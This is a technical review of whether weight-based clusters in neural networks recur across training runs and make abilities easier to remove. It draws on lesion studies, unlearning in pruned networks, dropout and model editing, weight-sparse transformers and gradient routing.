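Similar n-cuts across training runs show that the networks are about equally clusterable, but the networks could still contain different clusters. No published study seems to have tested whether weight-based clusters recur when training starts from different random weights, or whether they survive fine-tuning (further training of a finished network on new data). These questions matter because a method for removing an ability would be much more practical if people didn't have to locate the neurons responsible for it again in every network.

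The first obstacle is that a clustering algorithm may divide the same network differently from one run to the next. Bhandari and colleagues ran their algorithm 100 times on the same graph of language-model modules, counted how often each pair of modules was placed in the same community, and used those counts to choose the final communities. A study of recurrence would need a similar check, because instability in the algorithm could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between networks.

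The second obstacle is matching neurons across networks, because hidden neuron 7 in one has no particular relationship to hidden neuron 7 in another. But MNIST classifiers all have the same 784 input pixels and ten outputs, so researchers could check whether the same pixels and digits fall in the same cluster in each network. Fine-tuning makes the comparison easier, because each neuron keeps its place in the network.

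Studies of related structures suggest that general patterns recur more reliably than details. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) trained networks to add numbers and take the remainder, using a method designed to produce modules. The modules varied with the starting weights, but some features were common. For example, the number of modules was usually odd, which fits the paper's explanation that they vote on the answer.

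Adding random noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the starting weights left most modules in the same positions but substantially changed the connections from the second layer to the output. These networks were trained specifically to be modular, so ordinary networks with weaker clusters may be at least as sensitive.

Similar groups of neurons can appear in different networks even when the individual neurons don't match one to one. *Convergent Learning* (2015) compared two image networks trained from different random weights and found that both had groups of neurons that responded to the same features, such as diagonal edges. One group had four neurons in the first network and three in the second. These groups are based on similar activity, so they may not match clusters based on connections.

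The most systematic evidence concerns attention heads in language models. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations. They trained each configuration 50 times if it had up to eight layers and five times if it had 12. They then matched each head to the head in the same layer of another model whose attention pattern was most similar across 100 prompts. A score of 1 means that the two patterns were identical.

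In one eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable. These scores are somewhat inflated, because choosing the best of several candidates raises the score even when no head is a true counterpart. Bali and colleagues tried adding weight decay because layers with larger query weights, which help determine which tokens a head attends to, tended to be less stable. Switching from Adam to AdamW to add it made the heads noticeably more consistent in most of the deeper models, with almost no change in performance. So weight decay may make a network's internal structure more reproducible even if it doesn't make the network more clusterable.

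Neurons can also change roles during a single training run. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 elements of Python, such as "for" loops, through the pretraining of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For each element, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to it. These sets were still changing at the end of training, after about two trillion tokens (pieces of text).

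Python's grammar determines what follows some elements, so Wilam could test how much the model's predictions there depended on each set of neurons. Only 14% of the neurons selected at 84 billion training tokens were still in the set at the end of training, although the model's loss on these predictions had mostly stayed flat. Removing the final set raised the loss by 0.40 more than removing random neurons did. Removing the earlier set raised it by only 0.14 more, which was not clearly different from the effect of removing random neurons.

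The change was only partly random. When a neuron left a set, it later returned 57% of the time, compared with 17% for similar neurons outside the set at the same moment. Wilam suggests that a stable pool of neurons can support each element while the pool's most active members keep changing. A cluster large enough to contain the whole pool might therefore be more stable than a list of the most responsive neurons. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the functions of whole experts in T5 settled much earlier than those of individual neurons.

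Wilam's study covers one model during pretraining, at a constant learning rate. Fine-tuning usually involves far fewer steps and a lower learning rate, so it may move neurons around less. In a separate branch of the training run, change slowed when the learning rate fell, but the training data changed at the same time, so either could have caused the slowdown.

The 2023 paper *Emergence and reconfiguration of modular structure for synaptic neural networks* tracked which module each neuron belonged to in small networks that learn to recognize inputs they have seen before. It found that neurons changed modules more often as training progressed and accuracy rose. But among trained networks, those with more stable modules tended to remember better. These networks keep adjusting their connections while they run, which most language models don't do, so the result may not apply to them.

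### Current training practice

In 2021, Filan and colleagues described dropout as standard practice and pruning as non-standard. Dropout is no longer standard for large language models. GPT-2 and T5 used a dropout rate of 0.1, but dropout isn't reported for more recent open models such as LLaMA (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025, *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*). Large models are often trained on each piece of text only once, which leaves little opportunity for the overfitting that dropout prevents.

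Liu and colleagues tested this by training BERT and two Pythia models, the larger with 1.4 billion parameters, with and without dropout. Models without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Using dropout for only the first 35% of training also gave worse results than using none. Adding dropout to make a language model more clusterable would therefore probably make it perform worse. The MLP experiments used a dropout rate of 0.5, which is higher than any rate Liu and colleagues tested.

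Developers still commonly use weight decay, but usually through AdamW rather than the L2 penalty that Filan and colleagues tested. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) lists 28 leading language models, and every disclosed optimizer is a variant of Adam, AdamW or Muon, a newer method that evens out the singular values of each update.

The best weight decay setting can be higher than the usual 0.1. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters and then fine-tuned them. After fine-tuning, a setting of 1.0 gave the best results on reasoning tasks for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, while 0.3 was the best setting they tried for a model trained on 140 tokens per parameter. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) similarly found that 0.5 usually beat 0.1 in short training runs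 but not in the longest.

Han and colleagues explain that weight decay is now used mainly to improve optimization, since overfitting is less of a concern. Developers therefore choose its strength for reasons unrelated to clusterability, and the settings may differ considerably between models.

Repeating the MNIST experiments with AdamW would be a good first step because it would take little compute, and those runs were long enough for a typical weight decay setting to have a substantial effect. The same comparison would be practical in small language models, because changing weight decay often has little effect on performance. In a model with 130 million parameters, *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) found a validation loss of 3.112 without weight decay and 3.096 at the best setting, a difference of about 0.5%. Researchers could train several such models at each setting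 and compare how strongly their components form communities and whether the same communities recur.

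## Do these effects make it easier to remove something a network has learned?

Removing an ability from a trained network means that the network loses that ability, keeps its others, and does not regain the lost one after a little more training. A network can relearn almost anything with enough data, so a reasonable test is to compare it with a similar network that never had the ability. If the altered network needs far fewer examples to learn it, much of what the ability depended on was still there.

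A low n-cut doesn't guarantee that silencing a cluster will remove one ability and leave the others intact. Two weakly connected clusters might both recognize cats, so the ability would survive silencing one of them, or a single cluster might recognize both cats and dogs, so silencing it would remove both abilities. Weak connections can also carry strong signals. A neuron with a typical output of 50 contributes 5 to another cluster through a weight of 0.1, while a neuron with an output of 1 contributes only 1 through a weight of 1. Silencing the first neuron could badly disturb the other cluster, even though its connection adds little to the n-cut.

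The n-cut also doesn't measure how easily a network can relearn what was removed. Suppose a digit classifier has a cluster that combines strokes into a 7. If that cluster were silenced, other clusters would still detect the strokes, because the network also uses them to recognize a 1 or a 4. Training on a few examples of 7s might then be enough to rebuild the combination.

Removal also does not always require a low n-cut. A single output neuron is the worst possible cluster, with a crossing share of 1, but deleting the output neuron for 7 stops the network from ever answering 7 and leaves its ability to tell the other nine digits apart. The network would probably relearn 7 very quickly if given a new output neuron, because that neuron would only have to learn how to weigh features that the network still calculates.

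### Lesioning parts of clusters

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* contains the most direct test of whether clusters matter to what a network does. The researchers divided one MLP, trained on Fashion-MNIST with dropout and pruning, into ten clusters. They then lesioned only the part of each cluster that lies in a single hidden layer, because silencing a whole cluster would remove so many neurons that it would almost certainly cause serious damage. They lesioned each part by setting its neurons' incoming weights to zero, then measured the drop in test accuracy. They did the same for 100 random groups of equal size from the same layer.

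A part counted as important if it had at least 5% of the layer's neurons, if silencing it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and if this drop was larger than the drop from silencing any of the 100 random groups. Nine of the 24 parts met all three criteria.

| Hidden layer | Cluster | Share of the layer's neurons | Accuracy lost (points) | Average loss for random groups (points) |
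|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 5.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 12% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 3 | 25% | 18.7 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 5 | 32% | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 46% | 3.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2 | 53% | 4.3 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 23% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 41% | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 9 | 16% | 1.4 | 0.2 |

Of the other 15 parts, six were too small to qualify. Silencing any one of another five lowered accuracy more than silencing any of the random groups did, but by less than a point. Silencing any one of the remaining four did no more damage than silencing some of the random groups. One of these unimportant parts had about a quarter of the second layer's neurons, and silencing it lowered accuracy by 0.6 points.

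Silencing cluster 3's part of the first layer did about 50 times as much damage as silencing a random group of the same size, so the clusters are not arbitrary groups of neurons. But random groups are a weak baseline for this network. It was trained with a dropout rate of 0.5, which silenced about half of the hidden neurons at every step and so made the network robust to random losses. Silencing a random half of the third layer even raised accuracy slightly.

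Dropout could also explain the gap if it turns neurons into near-copies that share a cluster. Lesioning the cluster would then remove every copy, while lesioning a random group would usually leave some of them. The cluster lesion would do far more damage even if the cluster had no separate task. Repeating the lesions in MLPs trained without dropout would show how much of the gap depends on dropout, but the study tested only this one network.

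The study measured only overall accuracy, which is a bigger problem for judging removal. Each kind of clothing makes up a tenth of the test images, so a loss of 18.7 points could mean that the network had almost completely lost two of its ten classes, which would be close to a successful removal. The same loss could equally mean that the network had become worse at all ten, which would just be damage.

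A network can also lose a single ability with little change in its overall accuracy. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, found that a unit's selectivity for one class is a poor predictor of its effect on overall accuracy, but a good predictor of its effect on individual classes. With ten classes, a one-point drop in overall accuracy could come from a ten-point drop in one class. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, losing one class completely would lower overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a point.

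### Silencing two parts at once

The same study silenced pairs of important parts in different layers to find out how they depend on each other. If ℓ(X) is the accuracy lost by silencing part X, the additional loss from also silencing part Y is

δ(Y, X) = ℓ(X and Y) − ℓ(X)

The experimenters called part Y important given part X if silencing Y after X lowered accuracy by more than one additional percentage point, and if silencing X and Y together did more damage than silencing X with any of 50 random groups the size of Y. If one part stopped being important once the other was silenced, they inferred that information flows between the two. For example, silencing cluster 8's part of the third layer lowered accuracy by 1.3 points when done alone, but raised it by 0.9 points when cluster 3's part of the first layer was already silenced. This suggests that the later part depends on the earlier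 one.

Some pairs of lesions did much more damage together than separately. Silencing cluster 2's part of the second layer lowered accuracy by 3.5 points, and silencing cluster 8's part of the third layer lowered it by 1.3, but silencing both lowered it by 15.8. Perhaps each part can partly make up for the loss of the other. That would make removal harder, because silencing one cluster would leave a backup in the other. Alternatively, one lesion might make many predictions less certain without changing them, which accuracy wouldn't show, and a second might then change a large number at once.

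In this test, part of a cluster can count as "unimportant" even when silencing it does a lot of damage. Silencing cluster 2's part of the third layer caused a drop of 4.3 points, and silencing its part of the fourth as well caused a further drop of 19.9. The fourth-layer part still counted as unimportant because at least one random group of the same size did as much additional damage. The paper takes such results as a sign that the parts of cluster 2 pass information to each other, as a connected module should. They could also mean that after a serious loss in one layer, the network can't tolerate a large loss of any kind in the next.

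### Importance and coherence in other networks

Hod and colleagues extended the lesion test to CNNs and ImageNet classifiers, dividing the smaller networks into 16 clusters and the ImageNet ones into 32. They again silenced the part of a cluster that lay in one layer and compared the effect with that of silencing random groups of the same size from that layer, this time using 19 groups.

The Fisher statistic shows whether unusually many parts did more damage than random groups. If pᵢ is the rank of part i among its random groups, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1 and low when the part did more damage, the statistic is

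−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ

If the parts were no different from random groups, the average would be about 0.98. The effect measure instead describes the typical part by averaging 2x/(x + μ), where x is the damage from silencing a part and μ is the average damage from silencing its random groups. A value of 1 means equal damage, and 1.2 means that silencing the part did about 1.5 times as much damage.

The table shows the results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network, as in the n-cut experiments.

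| Network and dataset | Importance, Fisher statistic | Importance, effect measure | Difference between classes, effect measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 |
| Small CNN, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

All five networks had more parts of high importance than chance would produce. But in three of them, removing the typical part did less damage than removing a random group, so these networks must have had a few important parts among many unimportant ones. Hod and colleagues also tried clustering by activations and clustering each layer separately. Across all 20 combinations of network and method, the Fisher statistic for importance ranged from 1.10 to 2.54, but the effect measure was above 1 in only seven.

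In the VGGs trained on CIFAR-10, silencing a typical cluster did only about half as much damage as silencing a random group of neurons, the lowest ratio of any of the networks. Hod and colleagues trained these VGGs with dropout and an L2 penalty ten times as strong as the one Filan and colleagues used. Some of the clusters may therefore be nearly disconnected from the rest of the network, like those in some of the L2-trained MLPs. Silencing such a cluster would do almost no damage, whereas a random group would usually include some neurons that matter. If so, these clusters are easy to remove only because they contain so little of what the network learned.

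The last column is the most relevant to removal. For each lesion, Hod and colleagues measured the difference between the largest and smallest loss of accuracy on any class. A cluster that recognized only one class should produce a large difference. In all 20 combinations, the typical cluster produced a smaller difference than random groups did. In the MLPs, lesioning a cluster did more damage than lesioning a random group, but the damage was spread more evenly across the ten digits. The CIFAR-10 VGGs were a partial exception. Their Fisher statistic for this measure was 2.12, so a minority of clusters did affect some classes much more than others.

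Clusters might still specialize in something other than classes, such as edges or textures. To test this, Hod and colleagues optimized an image to activate all the neurons in a part as strongly as possible. Neurons that respond to similar features should be easier to activate together. They were, but the effect was modest for clusters based on the weights of the whole network. The effect measure ranged from 0.87 in the CIFAR-10 VGGs to 1.06 in the ImageNet VGG-19, so activation was at most about 13% stronger than for random groups. Clusters based on activations reached 1.33 in the CIFAR-10 VGGs, though this is less surprising because the method groups neurons that respond to images in similar ways.

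MLPs that added two digits shown side by side are a clearer example. Almost all their first-layer clusters responded mainly to one half of the image. Silencing such a cluster might stop the network from detecting one of the digits, but the experimenters didn't try this. It would also be an unusually easy case, because the two digits occupy different pixels.

In an appendix, Hod and colleagues make the most relevant comparison here, between VGGs trained with and without dropout and L2. They conclude that the unregularized networks had more important and coherent clusters on many measures. However, their tables of lesion results and image results give the same 16 values for the unregularized networks, although the two experiments measured different things, so at least one table must be wrong. The comparison is informative about lesions only if the lesion table is right. In that case, dropout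 and L2 together made the typical part much less important, lowering the effect measure from 1.03 to 0.68.

Neither lesion study retrained the damaged networks, so the results don't show how quickly the lost accuracy would return. Shi and colleagues' retention tests don't address this either, because they identify which weights are enough for a calculation, not what remains when those weights are removed.

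### Unlearning in pruned networks

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained network behave as if it had never seen certain training data. The ideal method is to retrain it from scratch without the data, but this is expensive, so researchers look for faster approximations. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning*, tested whether these approximations work better on pruned networks. In their main experiments, they pruned 95% of the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, removing the smallest weights in a single step, and then tried to make it forget one of the ten classes. They tested four methods:

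- Fine-tuning continues training for a few epochs on the other nine classes.
- Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the loss on the forgotten class.
- Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the weights, using an estimate of how much the remaining data depends on each one.
- Influence unlearning estimates how the weights would have differed without the forgotten images, and shifts them accordingly.

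The table gives average accuracies on the training images. "Dense" means unpruned.

| Method | Forgotten class, dense | Forgotten class, pruned | Other classes, dense | Other classes, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 77.5% | 26.4% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 6.9% | 1.9% | 92.6% | 87.7% |
| Fisher forgetting | 20.1% | 5.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
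| Influence unlearning | 12.2% | 0.5% | 98.0% | 97.2% |

Pruning helped all four methods remove the forgotten class. With fine-tuning and Fisher forgetting, accuracy on the other classes barely fell. With gradient ascent, it fell by about as much as accuracy on the forgotten class. Pruning itself also lowered accuracy on test images, from 94.8% to 91.8% for networks retrained from scratch.

Jia and colleagues also tested forgetting a random tenth of the training images. Pruning brought every method's results closer to those of retraining on average, but by less than in most of the single-class tests. Forgetting an image doesn't mean losing the ability to recognize it. A dense network retrained without the images still classified 94.6% of them correctly, because it had learned the same classes from the remaining images. So only the experiments on forgetting a whole class show much about removing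 an ability.

Another experiment used a network trained with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes it give a chosen wrong answer whenever a small patch appears in the image. A backdoor is closer than a class to the unwanted behavior a developer might want to remove. After pruning alone, the backdoor still worked every time. Fine-tuning weakened it, and the effect was greater when at least 90% of the weights had been pruned.

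### Do clusters explain the benefit of pruning?

None of the unlearning methods uses clusters, and Jia and colleagues' explanation for the benefit of pruning doesn't involve them. For a single example unlearned by gradient ascent, they derive an approximate upper limit on the distance between the resulting weights and those of a retrained network. The limit is proportional to

η² t ‖m ⊙ (θₜ − θ₀)‖ σ(m)

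Here η is the learning rate, t is the number of training steps, and θₜ − θ₀ is how far the weights moved during training. The mask m keeps only the weights that survive pruning, and σ(m) measures how sharply the loss curves along them. Pruning lowers the limit because fewer weights can differ. If all the weights had moved equally far, pruning 95% of them would reduce the distance term to about 22% (√0.05) of its original value. The reduction is probably smaller in practice, because magnitude pruning keeps large weights, many of which moved the furthest.

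The formula doesn't require the surviving weights to form clusters. A lower limit also doesn't prove that the actual error is lower, so the experiments are better evidence that pruning helps than the formula is.

Whether pruning helps with unlearning depends on the method. Jia and colleagues also tried SynFlow, which selects weights before training without using any data, and iterative magnitude pruning. SynFlow helped with unlearning, although usually less than pruning in a single step. Iterative pruning produced the most accurate sparse networks but didn't help with unlearning, and its unlearning results got worse as sparsity increased. Jia and colleagues attribute this to its heavy reliance on the training data, including the data to be forgotten, which means the choice of which connections to keep can itself preserve information about that data.

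More organized networks may not be easier to edit. Iterative pruning produced the clearest local receptive fields in MLPs, yet it was the one method that gave no benefit for unlearning. The gradual pruning in the clusterability experiments shares an important feature with it, since training continues on all the data while connections are removed. Those networks might therefore gain less from pruning than we would expect from Jia and colleagues' main results. Comparing networks with the same sparsity but different n-cuts would test directly whether clusters make unlearning easier.

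### Adding a penalty during removal

A developer may not need to prepare a network for unlearning during its original training. Jia and colleagues also started with dense networks and added an L1 penalty while fine-tuning on the data they wanted to keep. The penalty shrinks every weight, and training on the kept data restores only the weights that help fit it. They report a 77% gain in unlearning over ordinary fine-tuning when forgetting a whole class.

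When the task was to forget a random tenth of the images, starting with a strong penalty and gradually reducing it gave results closest to retraining on most measures. Accuracy on the forgotten images was 94.7%, almost the same as the retrained network's 94.6%. Test accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 94.4% for the retrained network and 87.3% with a constant penalty. The whole process took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 42 minutes for retraining.

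Weight decay during fine-tuning should have a similar but slower effect, since it also shrinks weights that the remaining data doesn't support. With typical AdamW settings, halving an unsupported weight would take about 20 passes through nine classes of CIFAR-10 in batches of 128, so a brief fine-tuning run would leave most of the weight in place. This estimate doesn't show whether weight decay during the original training makes later removal easier.

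Jia and colleagues evaluate unlearning by accuracy on the forgotten, remaining and test data, the time required, and whether an attacker can tell that the network was once trained on the forgotten images. They don't measure how fast the network relearns a forgotten class. A pruned network could relearn it slowly because it has few weights left, or quickly because those weights still encode features of the class. Retraining both the pruned and dense networks on a few forgotten images, while keeping the pruned weights at zero, would show which is the case.

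### Dropout and model editing

The only evidence here on dropout and language models concerns editing, which replaces one piece of knowledge with another. Liu and colleagues tried to change facts in BERT models trained with and without dropout. They shuffled the answers within each type of fact, so that a question about one subject would get another subject's answer. They then tested the edits on phrasings they had held back.

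They used two editing methods, MEND and ReFT. MEND trains a small additional network to convert the gradient for a new fact into a weight update that leaves unrelated facts unchanged. ReFT keeps the weights fixed and learns to adjust the model's internal activations at a few positions in the text.

After enough pretraining, MEND succeeded significantly more often in models trained without dropout (p < 0.0001 across five random seeds), though Liu and colleagues call those models only slightly more editable. Dropout made no significant difference with ReFT. Their explanation is that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit to the weights has to change every copy.

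If this is right, dropout could make a network both more clusterable and harder to edit. How hard editing becomes would depend on where the copies are. Silencing a cluster would remove all the copies inside it, but any copies in other clusters would each have to be found. The paired lesions in the Fashion-MNIST network weakly suggest that backups sit in different clusters, but that network and BERT have little in common besides dropout.

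The experiment doesn't establish that extra copies caused the difference. The models trained without dropout were also better language models, and better models may be easier to edit for other reasons. Editing is harder than removal in that the model has to produce a specific new answer, but easier in that the old knowledge can remain as long as the model gives the new answer. A closer test would turn off the neurons that contribute most to a fact and check how much of it remains, in models with equal loss but different dropout rates.

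### Much stronger sparsity

The training choices in the clusterability experiments change a network's structure only as a side effect. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made sparsity the main goal in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. At OpenAI, they trained small GPT-2-style transformers on Python code. After every AdamW update, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually lowering the number they kept. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, compared with one in ten in the pruned networks of Filan and colleagues. Gao and colleagues also limited activations so that about one in four is nonzero.

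The researchers then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. A circuit is the smallest set of components that can do the task almost by itself. An algorithm searched for components it could delete while keeping the loss on the task below a target. It deleted a component by fixing its activation at the average over the training data. The circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same overall loss.

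The circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for their tasks. Deleting only a circuit's components severely damaged performance on its task. Deleting a circuit comes much closer to removing an ability than silencing a cluster in an image classifier does, because the circuit is small and derived from a specific task.

Deleting a circuit could still harm other abilities. The circuit for closing strings uses two MLP neurons and two attention channels that detect the opening quotation mark, determine its type, and copy that type to the end of the string. The circuit uses only nine of these four components' 41 connections. The other 32 (about 78%) may contribute to something else. By that count, the circuit would not look like a separate cluster in the n-cut sense. Gao and colleagues also found that only some of the components they checked mean the same thing across all the training data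 as they do in the task.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. But it also notes that a weight with a clear role on one kind of text can take part in many other circuits and contribute differently to each. A developer would need to know these other roles before deleting the weight.

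Models this sparse are extremely inefficient to train and run, according to Gao and colleagues, and making a model sparser without making it larger worsens its predictions. Increasing the total number of weights while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved performance and made circuits smaller, but they had difficulty keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider such models unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with learned translations between their activations at each layer. This could help explain a dense model's behavior, but the results are preliminary.

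### Choosing the location in advance

Gradient routing is a more direct way to make an ability removable. During training, the developer labels the data that teaches the ability and restricts its gradients so that they update only a chosen set of weights. Deleting those weights later should remove the ability, without anyone having to find clusters that match it. However, the developer must decide before training what might need removing and must be able to recognize the relevant data. Unlabeled examples can still teach the same ability to the rest of the network, and other abilities can come to depend on the chosen weights. Gradient routing therefore needs the same tests as any other removal method, including a test of how quickly the ability returns.
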